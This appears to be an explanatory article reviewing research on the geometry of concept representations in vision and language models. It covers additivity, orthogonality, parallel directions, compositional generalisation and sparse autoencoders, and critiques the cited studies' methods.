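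Transfer can be perfect even when the angle isn't 90 degrees. If the step from blue to red in the additive arrangement is (c, 2) instead of (2, 2), then for any c between −1 and 1, classifiers trained on any three combinations identify both concepts correctly in the fourth. These values of c give angles from 63 to 117 degrees. The angle has to be exactly 90 degrees only because stability requires identical probabilities from every training set. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work.

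The theorem also requires every combination of values to exist, so, like the theory of Jiang and colleagues, it doesn't cover hierarchies such as "animal" and "mammal". And since it takes the vectors as given, it doesn't show that training will produce orthogonal ones.

A language model that stores more features than it has dimensions also can't meet the theorem's requirements for all of them at once. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, so separating all eight takes a third dimension. In general, k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has.

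### How close pretrained vision models come

Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of image models on three sets of images that systematically combine attributes such as shape, size and position. They estimated each attribute value's part of the representation by averaging the representations of all images with that value. To measure additivity, they kept only the directions that the classifiers used, whitened the representations and computed how much of the variance the sum of the parts explained.

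The R² was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. So the models are partly additive, but a large share of what the classifiers read isn't. Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations, including when the classifiers had trained on only 10% of combinations. This is a correlation across existing models, and better models might be both more additive and more accurate on unseen combinations for other reasons.

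The measure of orthogonality was the average absolute cosine between the parts for different concepts, without whitening. This average was about 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained models and 0.32 in a randomly initialised one. Parts for different values of the same concept had average cosines of 0.53 to 0.55.

The drop from 0.32 shows that training moves the concepts closer to right angles. The trained concepts are still less orthogonal than random directions in spaces of this size, which would have an average absolute cosine of 0.02 to 0.04, so the drop doesn't show that training selects for orthogonality.

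### More combinations, not just more images

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, varied the training data and tracked decodability, additivity and orthogonality separately. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to recognise two concepts at once, such as the colour and identity of a digit, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. To measure decodability, they fitted new probes to the trained network's vectors using examples of every combination.

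| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of new probes | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Concepts entangled |
| 25% to 75% | 100% | 60% to 80% | Additive and orthogonal structure starts to appear |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, low cosines |

The practical gap is clearest in the middle row, where both concepts are perfectly decodable but the network's own classifiers still misclassify at least a fifth of the new combinations. Their accuracy improves as the geometry becomes more regular, even though decodability is already at its maximum.

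Additivity and orthogonality improved together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The orthogonality figure is also hard to interpret. The paper gives the average cosine in the last phase as below 0.1 in one place and below 0.2 in another. Positive and negative cosines can also cancel in this average, which the 2026 paper avoids by using absolute values.

Adding up to four times as many images of the same combinations left accuracy on unseen combinations 60% to 80% lower. But each value in this test appeared in only one combination. If every red object is a square and every square is red, no number of images can show which property the word "red" refers to. The test shows that new combinations are necessary in this extreme case, but it gives little evidence about whether extra images help when the combinations are already varied.

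Additivity has a benefit of its own, even without right angles. In the additive arrangement, we can compute the missing red square from the other three combinations:

(2, 0) + (2, 2) − (0, 0) = (4, 2).

Uselis and colleagues prove a general version for two concepts with n values each. If the vectors are additive and the parts are as linearly independent as possible, two combinations per value are enough to build a classifier that works on all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. The 2026 theorem requires right angles because it relies on ordinary classifier training, which doesn't solve for the parts first.

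On pretrained models, this method exceeded 90% accuracy on new combinations for some concepts but was much less accurate for others. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

### Is three the same in digits and fingers?

In those experiments, red looks much the same on any shape, but a number can look completely different from one scene to another. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether 46 image models represent the change from two to three as the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They also tested nine other changes, including clean to dirty and young to old.

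Few pairs of photographs differ in only one respect, so they matched each image of one value with an image of the other, choosing the pairs that minimised the total distance between paired vectors. They then measured the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. When the pair and the average came from the same type of scene, they left that pair out of the average. They compared these cosines with those for randomly chosen pairs.

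| Change | Above baseline within a type of scene | Above baseline across types |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The near-perfect results within a type of scene are little evidence of anything beyond decodability. However we pair the images, the average difference equals the average vector for "three" minus the average for "two". A positive result therefore requires little more than that these two averages differ, which *LEACE* showed to be the condition for linear decodability.

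The results across scenes test for a shared number direction. In a network trained on labelled photographs, the number direction was detectable within every type of scene but carried over between types in only 4 of 12 comparisons. In a CLIP model, it carried over in all 12.

Although the directions carry over detectably between scenes, they are far from the same. In CLIP, the cosines across scenes were only 0.08 to 0.29. Noise in the differences between individual pairs lowers every cosine, but dividing by the cosine within the target scene roughly corrects for this. After the correction, the average directions for dots and spheres have a cosine of about 0.4 in CLIP and 0.7 in SigLIP, so even SigLIP's directions are about 45 degrees apart.

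In models whose directions agreed more, a classifier built from one type of scene also worked better on another after recentring on a few examples from the new scene. The rank correlation between agreement and transfer performance was 0.77 for two to three and 0.53 for foggy to sunny. Yang and colleagues' formula predicts this relation between parallel steps and transfer.

### Parallel directions and inference in language models

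Shared directions might also help a language model apply one piece of evidence to several cases. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studied this with a game in which the model answers "left" or "right" to nonsense words such as "baf". The game has two hidden contexts, and the correct answer to every word reverses when the context changes. A model that tracks the context can get the other words right after one wrong answer, while a model that memorises each word separately has to relearn them one at a time.

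Zeng and Wang ran Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and divided the sessions by whether the model made this inference. They then measured how well the model's internal vectors represented the word and the context. To get the transfer score, they trained a classifier on some words or contexts and tested it on others.

| Concept and type of session | Decoding accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Parallelism |
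|---|---|---|---|
| Word, without inference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word, with inference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Context, without inference | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Context, with inference | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

In sessions with inference, the directions for context were more parallel, but context was also easier to decode. Larger models made the inference more often, so the comparison partly reflects model size. Measurements from just before each new word appears are better evidence. At that point, context was about 90% decodable even in sessions without inference and 93% decodable in sessions with it, while parallelism differed more, at 0.60 without inference and 0.70 with it.

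Zeng and Wang also fine-tuned the model on other examples of the game, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and parallelism for context from 0.48 to 0.64. In a second experiment, they trained only the geometry, penalising the model when the steps for context, response or outcome pointed in different directions. This raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%, although the training never rewarded correct answers. Applying the penalty to the lower layers alone had little effect.

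The second experiment is the strongest evidence here that parallel directions are useful to a model. But the penalty uses the true context of every trial, which the model normally has to infer, so it may have strengthened the model's representation of context as well as making its directions more parallel. A control that made context easier to decode without making its directions parallel would separate the two explanations.

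The paper's scores don't measure the angle between different concepts, although it describes the resulting geometry as orthogonal. Context steps could be parallel to each other and still lie at 45 degrees to the response steps, as in the additive arrangement. In the main three-dimensional plots, the axes for context, response and outcome are perpendicular because the researchers constructed them that way.

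### When training makes steps parallel

Yang and colleagues' theory of linear networks, which gave the cosine between steps at the end of training, also describes how that cosine changes along the way. Let s be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average vector for any combination is then

m + s·a + c·b + sc·e,

where m is the overall average, a is the shape part, b is the colour part and e is the interaction between them. The shape step is 2(a + e) for red and 2(a − e) for blue, so the vectors are additive exactly when e is zero. If a and e are orthogonal, the cosine between the two steps is

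(|a|² − |e|²) / (|a|² + |e|²).

Each part grows separately during training. If λ is the strength of a part, its growth rate is proportional to

λ·λₓ·λᵧ / (1 + γλ)²,

where λₓ and λᵧ are the strengths of the same part in the inputs and in the required outputs, and γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is smaller. Growth is exponential at first and slows as λ increases. If shape is stronger than the interaction in the data, it pulls ahead early and the steps become more parallel. The interaction then partly catches up and the cosine falls again. Smaller initial weights prolong the exponential phase and allow a higher peak.

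Labels that give only the shape and the colour contain no interaction, so the steps end up parallel. But the theory assumes equal numbers of examples of all four combinations, so it doesn't cover combinations missing from training.

Yang and colleagues also show that deeper linear networks produce more parallel steps, while common nonlinear functions make the steps less parallel. In DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, removing nonlinearities made the steps more parallel and helped probes transfer better.

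None of this explains why colour and shape would be at right angles. To solve the equations, Yang and colleagues assume that a, b and e are mutually orthogonal from the start. The colour part b doesn't appear in the formula for the cosine between shape steps, so its angle to the shape part has no effect on how parallel those steps are.

### Assumed angles in a sparse autoencoder

The angles between features also matter when researchers search for concepts without using labels. A standard sparse autoencoder computes all its features at once, which works best if they are nearly orthogonal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that hierarchical concepts don't meet this condition, because features at the same level may overlap even if features from different levels are orthogonal. It also argues that existing autoencoders fail to recover this structure faithfully.

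For example, let the feature for "animal" be (1, 0, 0), the feature for "dog" (0, 1, 0) and the feature for "wolf" (0, 0.8, 0.6). A text about a dog has the vector (1, 1, 0). Taking its dot product with each feature gives 1 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "wolf", although the text isn't about wolves. A threshold above 0.8 would remove the false reading but also miss weaker mentions of wolves. With only three features, the encoder could learn weights that cancel the overlap, but it can't do this for every feature when there are more features than dimensions.

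The paper's alternative, based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit, picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. In the example, subtracting "animal" leaves (0, 1, 0). "Dog" now has the highest reading, and subtracting it reduces the reading for "wolf" to zero. The standard method uses the same three directions and the same vector but also detects "wolf".
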